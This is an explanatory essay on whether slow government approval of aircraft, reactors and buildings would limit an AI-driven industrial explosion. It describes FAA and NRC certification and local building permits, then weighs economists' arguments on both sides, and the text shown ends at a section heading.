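# Would the Slow Approval of Aircraft, Reactors and Buildings Hold Back an AI-Driven Industrial Boom?

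## Hardware approval and the idea of an industrial explosion

In most countries, a public authority must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, a new reactor before it runs, and a new building before anyone moves in. Some researchers expect that artificial intelligence able to do nearly all human work would make physical production grow extremely fast, as robots and factories built more robots and factories. People disagree about whether approval requirements would prevent that growth or only slow parts of it.

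Approval takes two broad forms. Product certification is official approval of a design or product before anyone may sell or use it. A site permit is permission to build or operate something at a particular place. Aircraft mainly need product certification, buildings mainly need site permits, and reactors usually need both. The details below describe the American system. Other countries divide the work differently, but the basic kinds of approval are similar.

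### Aircraft

An airliner needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, before it can carry passengers. The rules are in *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

The type certificate approves the design. An applicant submits test reports, calculations and the "type design", which includes the drawings, specifications, and the materials and manufacturing processes that determine the structure's strength. The type design must also contain anything else an inspector would need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison, which makes the approval reusable. The FAA examines all this, completes its tests and inspections, and decides whether the aircraft meets the standards for airworthiness, noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. A design that misses an airworthiness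 rule can still pass if other features provide an equivalent level of safety.

When the existing rules contain no adequate standard for a novel feature, the FAA writes safety standards for that one product, called "special conditions". These are meant to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules.

Much of the work comes before the official flight tests. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency first sets the "certification basis", the rules that the specific design must satisfy. The manufacturer then drafts a certification plan for each regulation, listing the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance. FAA inspectors later check the prototypes against the design and authorise the flight tests.

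The second approval, the production certificate, concerns the manufacturer's ability to make copies. The company must describe a quality system that covers its suppliers, manufacturing processes, measuring equipment and handling of faulty parts, and the FAA audits that system. The company must also flight-test every aircraft it makes, except those it exports unassembled, and get FAA approval before moving production to a new location.

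Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. If a new aircraft's manufacturer has a production certificate, the applicant has nothing further to prove, although the FAA may inspect the aircraft. If the manufacturer doesn't have one, the FAA must inspect the aircraft and find that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. So with a production certificate, the FAA largely supervises the factory instead of inspecting finished aircraft.

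### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors, and an applicant can choose among three sets of rules. Part 50 dates from 1956, Part 52 from 1989 and Part 53 from March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

Under Part 50, a company first obtains a construction permit, then an operating licence once it can describe the final design. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, last revised in 2020, lists what the staff examine: the plant's design, its response to hypothetical accidents, the surrounding population, the geology and earthquake risk, the discharges into the environment and the emergency plans. Much of this list concerns the site and would need fresh study for an identical reactor elsewhere.

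Part 52 merges the two steps into one combined licence to build and, with conditions, operate a plant. The licence specifies inspections and tests, with criteria for passing them, and the NRC lets the finished plant start up only after verifying that it has passed them.

Part 52 also lets companies settle questions about the design and the site separately and in advance. A design certification approves a standard reactor design independently of any site. The eCFR's *Part 52—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* defines a standard design as one usable for many units or at many sites "without reopening or repeating the review". An early site permit approves a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it.

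The certified design includes "site parameters", the assumed physical, environmental and demographic features of the site. The early site permit includes "design parameters", the assumed features of the reactor. A company that applies for a combined licence can cite both documents, and the NRC does not reconsider the issues they settled. The company then mostly has to show that the real reactor and site fit the assumptions, and deal with whatever neither document covered. A company may also skip both approvals and have everything reviewed in its licence application.

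A company can also get a manufacturing licence, which allows it to make reactors in a factory but not to install or run them. This resembles an aircraft maker's production certificate, but a new aircraft from an approved factory gets its own certificate almost automatically, while a factory-made reactor still needs a licence for the place where it will run.

Part 53 keeps this structure. The eCFR's *Subpart H—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* provides for the same kinds of design approval, permit and licence. What changes is the technical standards, which now apply to any type of reactor. Part 50 was written with light-water reactors in mind, the common type cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions.

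The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors, in a rule called Part 57. According to the NRC's page on the proposal, a 2025 presidential order directed it to create a process for "high-volume licensing" of microreactors and modular reactors, and to consider general licences, which grant permission by rule to everyone who meets stated conditions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one application under Part 57 could cover a construction permit and any number of operating licences for reactors of essentially the same design, at one site or several. A separate NRC proposal of July 2026 would keep the basic kinds of approval but make some last longer. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that it would remove the expiry date from early site permits and extend manufacturing licences to 40 years, from a current maximum of 15.

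### Buildings

Local building departments approve buildings in the United States, and no American agency certifies them the way the FAA certifies aircraft. The departments apply a building code adopted by the state or city, usually a version of the International Building Code, a model text from the International Code Council. The code sets requirements for structural strength, fire safety, exits and much else. Before construction starts, the owner submits drawings to the department, whose staff check them against the code in a step called plan review. If the drawings pass, the department issues a permit. Inspectors then visit at set stages, such as before the builder pours the foundations or closes up the walls, and after a final inspection the department allows people to occupy the building. Land-use permission and any environmental permits are separate.

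Building codes often have no rule for new materials and methods. A local official may accept an alternative that performs as well as what the code prescribes. To avoid proving this from scratch in every town, a manufacturer can pay a specialist organisation, such as the ICC Evaluation Service, for an evaluation report. The organisation reviews test results and states the conditions under which the product satisfies the code. Officials in many places rely on these reports, but any official can still reject the product.

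Some localities, however, approve a standard house plan in advance, which shortens the review of later copies, though each house still needs its own permit. Manufactured homes, which factories build on a permanent chassis to a federal standard, are regulated more like aircraft. Inspectors approve the design and supervise the factory, and local government mainly controls where and how the home is installed.

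### Designs, units and sites

An authority can approve a design once, approve every unit, or approve every site. All three happen in practice, often for the same object.

| | Design | Each unit | Each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Type certificate | Airworthiness certificate, nearly automatic if the maker has a production certificate | None for the aircraft itself; the FAA must approve a change of factory location |
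| Reactor | Design certification, if the developer seeks one | Combined licence, or construction permit and operating licence | Covered by the same licence; an early site permit can settle much of it beforehand |
| Building | Usually none for the whole building; evaluation reports for new products | Plan review, permit and inspections | Covered by the same permit, plus any land-use and environmental permissions |

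The difference matters because the three kinds of approval increase at different rates as production grows. A company that builds 1,000 identical aircraft needs one type certificate, one production certificate and 1,000 airworthiness certificates that each take the FAA little effort. A company that builds 1,000 identical warehouses in 1,000 places needs 1,000 building permits. If both double their output, the aircraft maker still needs only one type certificate, but the warehouse company needs another 1,000 permits.

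This assumes that the design stays the same. A manufacturer that keeps improving its product has to return to the regulator with each important change. If the FAA finds that a change is so extensive that it would have to repeat almost the whole investigation of the aircraft, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. Reactors and buildings normally stay where they are built, so each unit is tied to its site.

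### Explosive growth and the growth loop

Explosive growth here means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. This threshold is common in writing on the subject. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take it from earlier work by the researcher Tom Davidson, but they also require output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, so that a world economy merely recovering from a collapse does not count.

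An economy's doubling time is how long it takes to double its physical output. At a steady annual growth rate $g$, it equals $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%.

Why would AI make such rates possible at all? In the simpler of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, output depends on labour and capital together. Today investment can buy more machines and buildings but cannot buy more people, so extra capital brings less and less. If AI systems can take the place of workers, investment buys both, and doubling both doubles output. The combined stock of AI workers and capital then grows at a rate of roughly

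$$g = s\frac{Y}{V} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that goes into investment, $Y$ is yearly output, $V$ is the value of the stock and $\delta$ is the fraction that wears out each year. Take an invented case in which a fifth of output goes into investment, 5% of the stock wears out each year, and the stock produces 1.75 times its own value annually. It grows by about 30% a year. Better technology raises $Y/V$ and speeds this up. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they count regulation among the main reasons for uncertainty.

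The physical stock in that equation is a chain of mines, materials, machines, robots, chips, energy and buildings. This chain is the growth loop. Such an economy can grow only if it copies every part of the chain or finds a substitute for any part it can't copy. An industrial explosion happens if the loop runs fast, with AI-run robots and factories building more robots and factories so that production compounds rapidly.

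### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The fullest short description of the idea is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect the industrial explosion to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and to run more slowly. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Data on physical tasks is also more expensive to collect.

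In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers carry phones or wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them in real time. AI also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs into manual work would double it again. They round this twelvefold gain to tenfold. The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently human bodies can work. This stage needs advances in AI but no new kinds of robot, so it could start early, though Davidson and Hadshar note that regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect its pace.

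The second stage consists of fully autonomous robot factories. Robots gradually take over physical work until they can do all of it, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar picture a large collection of machines in many factories, each making parts for others, that can reproduce the collection as a whole, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human workers, and more specialised forms would replace them later. The measure of speed at this stage is the robot doubling time, which is how long the number of robots and similar machines takes to double. Forethought very tentatively puts the initial doubling time at a year or a few years. This measure covers less than world output, which also includes everything people buy that robots do not make.

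The third stage is nanotechnology. Large machines eventually reach a physical limit on how fast they can build things, and smaller ones can go faster. Bacteria multiply faster than large animals, and a small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in material more quickly relative to its weight. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect designers to keep shrinking machines, ending with atomic-scale devices that can build a very wide range of structures. This stage is the most speculative, and their evidence that it could work comes mainly from biology, where organisms with brains, such as fruit flies and rats, can also multiply quickly. To sustain growth that is useful to people, the tiny machines would also have to build everything a modern economy uses, perhaps through several generations of larger machines.

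## The case that approval would hold growth down

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (January 2023), the American economist Eli Dourado asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He was thinking of total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Computers, the internet and smartphones had transformed office work, yet US productivity had grown slowly for most of the time since the 1970s. Dourado thought the same might happen with AI, because the worst obstacles in the largest industries were legal and political.

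In housing, he wrote, land-use policy is the main reason big cities are expensive, and it depends on local politics. In energy, anyone who wants to build a wind farm, a reactor, a pipeline or a mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. AI might discover better battery materials, but he knew of no reason to think it would shorten those delays. In transport, he pointed to the ban on supersonic flight over the United States, by then 50 years old, and to the federal government's refusal to let cargo trains run with one fewer crew member. In health, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he called industry dysfunction.

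He made an exception for media, because publishing a film requires no environmental review and the US Constitution protects the right to publish. But media makes up perhaps 2% of world output, so even a large increase in AI-made entertainment would hardly change the total.

Dourado concluded that without hard political work on these rules, stagnation would continue "no matter how good AI models get". His claim covers AI of any ability, so AI's progress since 2023 does not refute it. He admitted that he could be wrong, recalling that as a teenager he had watched an early online video at about one frame a second and decided that the technology would never work.

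Only some of the items on his list involve waiting for approval. The supersonic rule was a ban, and the crew rule raised the cost of a service that was already legal. Energy projects and new drugs are better examples, because their developers have a design and must wait for permission to use it.

He has continued to make this argument since. Marginal Revolution's *You Can See the End of the Great Stagnation Everywhere* (2025) reported his latest productivity figure, an annualised fall of 3.88% in the first quarter of 2025, and remarked that it was too early for AI to affect the figure. A single quarter is weak evidence either way. In August 2025 he discussed why AI "might not automatically solve our productivity problems", according to the episode notes for The Generalist's *Reviving Forgotten Technologies* (2025).

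### Five premises

Applied to official approval of hardware, the argument runs as follows:

1. Very fast growth needs new hardware.
2. New hardware needs official approval.
3. Approval time does not shrink as AI makes design faster.
4. The goods that need approval have no adequate substitutes.
5. Governments will keep the rules.

If all five premises hold, the growth loop can expand only as fast as authorities approve its parts, however quickly AI designs them. The premise about approval is ambiguous because some approvals cover a design and others cover a single site. A type certificate covers any number of identical aircraft, so the argument is strongest where designs keep changing or every site needs its own permit. Each proponent defends some of the premises and assumes others.

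### Why software would not be enough

Dourado uses his 2% figure for media to argue that hardware is needed. Timothy Taylor, an economist who edits the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, makes a similar argument about software in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on his blog Conversable Economist. Software accounts for about 2% of US spending, and he argues that if it became free and unlimited, people would be better off but the economy would still need land, energy and physical goods. The think tank Economic Innovation Group extends the point to research in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, arguing that millions of artificial scientists could produce more ideas, but those ideas would still face barriers to implementation.

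The economist Matt Clancy gives the broadest defence of the claim that hardware needs approval. In a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, published as *The Great Inflection?*, he predicted "a billion little bottlenecks". New buildings and infrastructure need planning permission and environmental assessments, drugs need trials, and autonomous aircraft need clearance from the FAA. He also listed many obstacles unrelated to government, such as scarce materials, missing training data and the time crops take to grow. He thought no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, which both debaters defined as growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, but that together they probably would. He gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance if AI could do most human work, and Besiroglu gave it 65%.

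Clancy's list shows that approval requirements are common, but not that they cover the particular machines an industrial explosion would need. Neither he nor Dourado tries to measure this coverage.

### Why faster design might not mean faster approval

Dourado made his best argument on speed in a podcast interview with City Journal (2024). He credits SpaceX's success to building crude versions quickly and learning from them. Its giant Starship rocket began as Starhopper, a stubby test vehicle that lifted off, moved a little to the side and landed. As Dourado described the rules, a nuclear company could not spend $5 million and three months on an equally rough reactor in the desert, because even that would need a full NRC licence. The company therefore had to seek approval without the data a cheap prototype would have provided, some of which could have supported the application.

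This would matter more as AI improved. A company with AI engineers could have a revised design ready within days of each test, so waiting for permission to run the next test would take up nearly all of its development time. Dourado also pointed to the limit on how many applications an agency can handle. SpaceX hopes to launch several times a day, and he doubted that the FAA could issue launch licences at that rate, since it had built no system for doing so.

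The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications and getting them adopted, and expect the economic effects to take decades. Safety is one cause of the delay. Prospect reports that the two have studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and that these systems often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they also list the need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation.

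Narayanan and Kapoor write about the adoption of AI itself. An inspector can test a pump designed by AI like any other pump. But AI would control the robots in an industrial boom, and a robot working near people could meet the same kind of rare situation that held up self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the premise that approval stays slow for such machines, because some faults appear only in use and better design therefore does not remove the need for long trials. For ordinary hardware, the premise remains an assumption.

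Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, made the point about medicine in a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. He said a company can invent as many proteins as it likes, but it has no medicine until the US drug regulator approves one, and doctors must then learn to use it.

Besiroglu disputes the premise. He told Clancy that AI developers could run many tests at once, launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs together instead of one a year. They could also plan more informative experiments and replace some with simulations. Clancy thought all of this was possible but speculative. Parallel tests would certainly help with some questions. A hundred engines on test stands reveal rare faults sooner than one does, but no single part ages any faster. Simulations shorten approval only if the regulator accepts them as evidence,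 which requires a government decision as well as better technology.

### Weak links and missing substitutes

Suppose a factory can make any number of airframes but can buy only 100 approved engines a year. It can finish only 50 twin-engine aircraft a year, and improving the airframe plant would not raise that number. This illustrates the weak-link idea that when inputs complement each other, the slowest one limits total output.

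In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but he expects the large gains to come only once machines can do the vast majority of the remaining human tasks. He notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. In one of his illustrative calculations, reported by Conversable Economist, output rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

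In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build the idea into a model of the US economy. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Most growth therefore came from automating more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

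In the model's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If automation everywhere moves as fast as it has in the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Weak links in this model delay the explosion for a long time, until machines take over the last human tasks.

The length of the delay is disputed. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links.

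None of these figures measures the effect of approval. The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that people still perform, and the model includes no regulator. Taylor added that slow political change could also be a weak link. Jones and Tonetti defend the general claim that important inputs are hard to replace, but an approved reactor is hard to replace only if a factory could not run on solar panels instead.

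Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at industries. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in January 2025 why AI would not produce growth above 20%, Cowen answered that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the US economy. He expected them to use AI badly, and said replacing them would take perhaps 30 years. In the meantime they would take a growing share of spending because of "cost disease", in which slow industries become relatively expensive as other industries become more productive and their goods get cheaper.

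In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (February 2025), Cowen guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth. He repeated the figure in January 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026). Raising annual growth from 2% to 2.5% would cut the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28.

Cowen told *The Economist* that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That’s Not So Bullish*). Regulation was only one of his possible examples, along with energy, human stupidity and data. His slow half of the economy also consists mostly of services. Schools and government offices could stay inefficient for 30 years while robot factories multiplied elsewhere, so his argument is stronger against rapid growth in total output than against an industrial explosion.

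### Whether governments would keep the rules

Dourado mostly assumes this premise. He warns about what happens if the rules stay, and he has spent his career trying to change them, including a period as a self-described "regulatory hacker" at Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner.

Clancy defends a weaker version of the argument. He expects governments to adapt their regulations to advanced AI eventually, but through "the slow and messy world of democratic policymaking". By the time they finish, the industries where AI helps least may make up a large share of the economy. Reform would have to lag behind AI for a long time, though not forever, to block explosive growth.

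Garicano argues that professions would use regulation to block automation. If AI could handle a house sale or a diagnosis for free, he says, lawyers would get their bar association to make it illegal to sell a house without a lawyer's signature, and doctors would turn to their own association. The law would then require human work that technology had made unnecessary. These tasks would become weak links of the kind Jones describes, because a task that the law reserves for people cannot be automated. But Garicano's examples are professions, whose members are organised and would lose their income. He doesn't identify a similar group that would defend the slow approval of, say, industrial robots. He also concedes that growth could jump once AI works without supervision.

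In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond replies to Erdil and Besiroglu that anyone who expects growth to break through regulatory barriers is also forecasting "massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime. Present institutions, he argues, couldn't handle so much economic activity. Abolishing the rules therefore looks disruptive, and governments that value stability might refuse to do it. But Hammond also finds it hard to imagine those institutions surviving even a fraction of that pace of change, so he doesn't show that they would last.

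### Regretting the brake and welcoming it

Dourado predicts that slow approval would hold growth down, and he regrets it. He calls the obstacles to growth "self-imposed". He told City Journal that cities could build far more homes with no new technology, and that only policy prevents it. Clancy makes a forecast but takes no position on whether slower growth would be good.

Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in the delay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be)" external to those systems. AI affects society when people deploy it, so the long path from a new capability to its widespread use gives institutions many chances to intervene. If regulators can refuse or delay a dangerous use, it matters less how fast laboratories improve their models. This is a reason to keep control over deployment,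 but it doesn't justify every existing wait, since a slow queue for warehouse permits gives the public little control over AI.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not Charles Jones), welcomes bottlenecks because he thinks they can sustain meaningful, well-paid jobs. He argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always leaves some problems that only people can solve. But the bottlenecks he means are human skills, and an approval delay protects a worker's income only if it keeps that worker's job necessary.

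Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link to damage the whole chain. A criminal could use AI to hack the financial system years before AI had made anyone much richer, and the approval process for new aircraft and reactors would not prevent it.

### When the gains from removing obstacles are larger

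Rules survive partly because few people would gain enough from changing them to fight for the change. Besiroglu's main reply to Clancy is that AI would make the gains much larger. He accepts that regulation has held back nuclear energy and human genetic modification, but argues that neither had the potential to multiply world output many times over. An economy that grows by 30% a year becomes almost 14 times as large in ten years, while one that grows by 2.5% a year becomes 28% larger. If approval really were the limit on growth, a government that kept its approval times unchanged would give up most of that difference.

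The same reply appears in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review. It grants that intense regulation could prevent explosive growth but considers this unlikely, given "formidable incentives" for many separate actors and the falling cost of developing AI. The point about cost applies more to software than to hardware, because a reactor or a large factory is much harder to hide than a cheap training run. Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the cost of training a given AI system fell by about 60% a year, which would soon make unlicensed training hard to detect.

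Damon Binder, interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, estimates that a self-replicating economy could double in roughly a year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. He bases this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He also argues that competition would make it hard for countries to hold back while their rivals grew.

Besiroglu also describes how the rules could fall if AI made most human labour worthless. Workers would lose bargaining power, and the owners of AI-run industry could end up writing the regulations. He calls this prospect unfortunate and says that nobody can be confident how regulation will turn out.

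Large gains do not guarantee reform, as housing shows. Dourado believes that cheaper and denser cities would benefit almost everyone, but local opponents still block them. Such resistance might be easier to overcome if output rose vastly, because a government could compensate the losers and still have much of the gain left. But the government would have to believe in the increase before seeing it. Clancy objects that Besiroglu's political argument assumes very powerful AI. If data shortages, slow tests or other obstacles keep AI's early effects modest, there will be less pressure to change the rules.

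## The case that growth would go around approval

Researchers who expect an industrial explosion generally accept that regulation would slow it. They doubt regulation would stop it, partly because an economy can grow a lot by copying existing machines, and partly because they expect some government to permit whatever the others forbid.

### Growth by copying

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the economy could double about once a year. He assumes AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. Once factories can build robots to do the work, he argues, the economy can expand by making more of the machines it already has. Economists usually hold that a rich country needs new ideas to keep growing, but Binder says this is true only while nobody can manufacture workers.

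Binder's argument weakens the premise that very fast growth needs new kinds of hardware, though he doesn't discuss aircraft certificates or building permits. If growth consists of more cranes, transformers and machine tools of existing types, their makers have little new to submit to a regulator. The robots would be new, and so would some of their tools, since Binder expects tools that attach directly to a robotic arm to replace some made for human hands.

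Copying does much less to avoid site permits, because ten times as many factories need far more land and construction. Designs also wouldn't stay fixed for long. Binder expects that within a few doublings, AI systems would vastly outnumber human minds and transform production with new technology. Slow product certification could hold back that further acceleration, but the growth he calculates doesn't depend on the acceleration.

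The fastest-growing economy in his calculation makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories. Its workers are machines such as robotic arms and self-driving excavators. He writes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is "irrelevant to how fast this economy can grow". Several of Clancy's and Garicano's examples came from rules on medicines and professional licences, which a country could therefore keep without slowing the growth loop. Its rules on construction and power plants matter more, because both are part of the loop.

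Reactors may be easier to do without. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's longer series on the same calculation, treats nuclear power and solar power with storage as alternatives. Growth with either is slower than with fossil fuels, but the essay still estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

Binder also answers the weak-link argument. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because those who did the other 19 can move to the remaining one. The same could hold for tasks the law reserves for people, such as inspecting buildings. Extra inspectors would shorten the wait for inspections, but not a test that has to run for two years.

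In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy granted that some sectors might face no real obstacles and see explosive progress. But he argued that unless people wanted vastly more of what those sectors made, their products would become cheap and count for little in GDP. Binder avoids this problem by measuring physical output, arguing that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its price. Both could be right, since slow approval of the goods people pay most for could keep measured growth below 30% a year while robots and factories multiplied.

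### Someone would say yes

Binder writes that regulation will "undoubtedly slow deployment", but he thinks a complete stop is very unlikely, because companies could build an automated economy almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state banned robots, companies would build in the next one. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and AI systems, despite a permanent temptation to do so.

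Two of his figures suggest how strong that temptation might be. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. And in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

The rules in these examples limit robots and AI. A slow factory permit is a different obstacle, although moving to another jurisdiction could get around it too. Binder also says more about what could happen than about how likely it is. A user who reposted Forethought's interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that he shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

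Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, that the number of builders would grow along with the number of things to build. He was responding to the host, Rob Wiblin, who said that the growth Shulman described might require thousands of nuclear plants every couple of months, when the world now struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman said that physical production has already risen a thousandfold or more since there were only about 10 million people, and that a much larger population of robots would raise it again.

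Shulman accepts that rich countries restrict the building of homes, factories and power plants, at great cost to themselves. But China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and governments allow more construction when the payoff is larger. He expects some government, such as the United Arab Emirates, to turn its territory into a regulatory haven, meaning a country or zone that attracts investment by approving what others forbid or delay. Even if the United States blocked construction that would bring incomes of a million dollars a person, he thinks the Emirates would allow it if they could multiply their own income a hundredfold. Stricter countries would see the result and feel pressure to change. AI would help too, since cheap AI lawyers could handle the paperwork and AI advisers could help politicians and voters revise the rules.

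This partly answers the objection that a government would have to believe in the gains before seeing them, since only the first country has to do so.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a way around approval that could work inside one country. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), written after he worked on a forecasting scenario called AI 2027, he suggests special economic zones, areas exempt from a country's ordinary regulations, where superintelligent AI systems could build factories. These zones could be in a desert. He expects rivalry with China to motivate this. He writes that a delay of more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide" if full automation meant growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation meant 25%.

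Alexander admits that not everything can happen in such zones. At first, AI systems might have to use existing car factories with human workers in ordinary cities such as Detroit, though a small zone might cover a few blocks. Existing factories offer another way around approval, since they already have buildings and many of the permits they need. AI companies could afford them. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI was worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

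Existing plants can support only limited growth, and further growth needs new construction. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, running equipment around the clock nearly halves the time until energy output first doubles, but converting old buildings and machinery to new uses saves a few months at most. Alexander's precedent for rapid construction is Willow Run, the Second World War factory that was turning out a bomber every hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. Willow Run had almost unlimited money and official support, so it shows what industry can do once a government wants the output, but it is little evidence of how a government comes to want it. Alexander is sceptical of the scenario's claim that superintelligent AI could manage a similar conversion of industry in one year.

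### Nuclear weapons or nuclear power?

Erdil and Besiroglu compare two attempts to control nuclear technology. Regulation has held back nuclear power in many countries, but arms control has worked less well, and weapons have spread despite cooperation between governments. Erdil and Besiroglu expect attempts to restrain AI to resemble arms control, because AI would be worth far more than nuclear electricity and might give a country an overwhelming military advantage.

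Erdil and Besiroglu also look at the Industrial Revolution, when England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its new technologies from rivals. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and by the 1840s the government had come to see the bans as futile and repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but see no compelling reason to expect it to hold growth at historical rates for several decades. They call it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, but do not rule it out.

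Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict concerns rules on training and deploying AI, such as restrictions on very large training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and copyright laws that put training data off limits. It does not carry over directly to the approval of aircraft, reactors and buildings. Much of their case is that governments would struggle to enact such AI rules, coordinate them worldwide and enforce them as AI became cheaper to train. The laws and agencies for approving hardware already exist, and a country can enforce its own requirements alone. Opponents of an existing permit requirement also need the legislature, or at least the regulator, to act, whereas opponents of a new AI law win if the legislature does nothing.

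The English bans are also an imperfect precedent, because they were meant to deny other countries machines that English manufacturers used freely. Their failure shows how hard it is to confine a profitable technology to one country, which supports Binder and Shulman's argument about relocation. It is weaker evidence that a government will relax its rules on what people may build at home.

The argument from incentives carries over best, because it doesn't depend on which rule is limiting growth. Both kinds of regulation also apply to data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu think advanced AI's large physical footprint makes it easier to regulate, and a data centre needs permits and a power supply like any other large building.

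### Slower growth in different places

A middle view is that approval would delay growth and change what companies build and where, but wouldn't prevent growth altogether. Binder expects both delay and relocation. Davidson and Hadshar, at Forethought, call the incentives for an industrial explosion "huge" but say none of its stages is inevitable, because people may choose to stop at some point.

Unequal waits for approval would change what gets built. Suppose a company can get permission for a solar farm in one year and for a reactor in four. If an economy running on solar power doubles every year, it will grow eightfold between the solar farm's approval and the reactor's. Investors would build solar first, and the reactor would be a small addition to a much larger system. An economy like this might have enormous numbers of machine tools, warehouse robots and solar panels long before it had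 many new types of airliner. Companies might also crowd onto a few large sites where they already had permission to build.

Growth can go around slow approval only if something can replace the item awaiting it. If only reactors could power factories, growth would slow to the pace of licensing. In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Besiroglu proposed a test for scarce materials that can also be applied to approvals. A material could seriously limit growth only if the economy can't do without it, even advanced technology can't provide a substitute, and great effort can't raise the supply about tenfold. For approvals, the last condition would be that even with great effort, regulators couldn't decide about ten times as many applications.

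Shulman pointed out that Tesla and Amazon grew by 30% or even 50% a year, even though they had to build factories and warehouses. Wiblin doubted that a whole economy could do the same, because a growing company can draw trained people and equipment from the rest of the economy. Shulman replied that Tesla bought so many batteries that its suppliers had to expand too. Wiblin's doubt also applies to permits. One company can choose towns that approve factories quickly, but if every company grew at that pace, those towns would face many times more applications.

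### Does a large prize bring permission?

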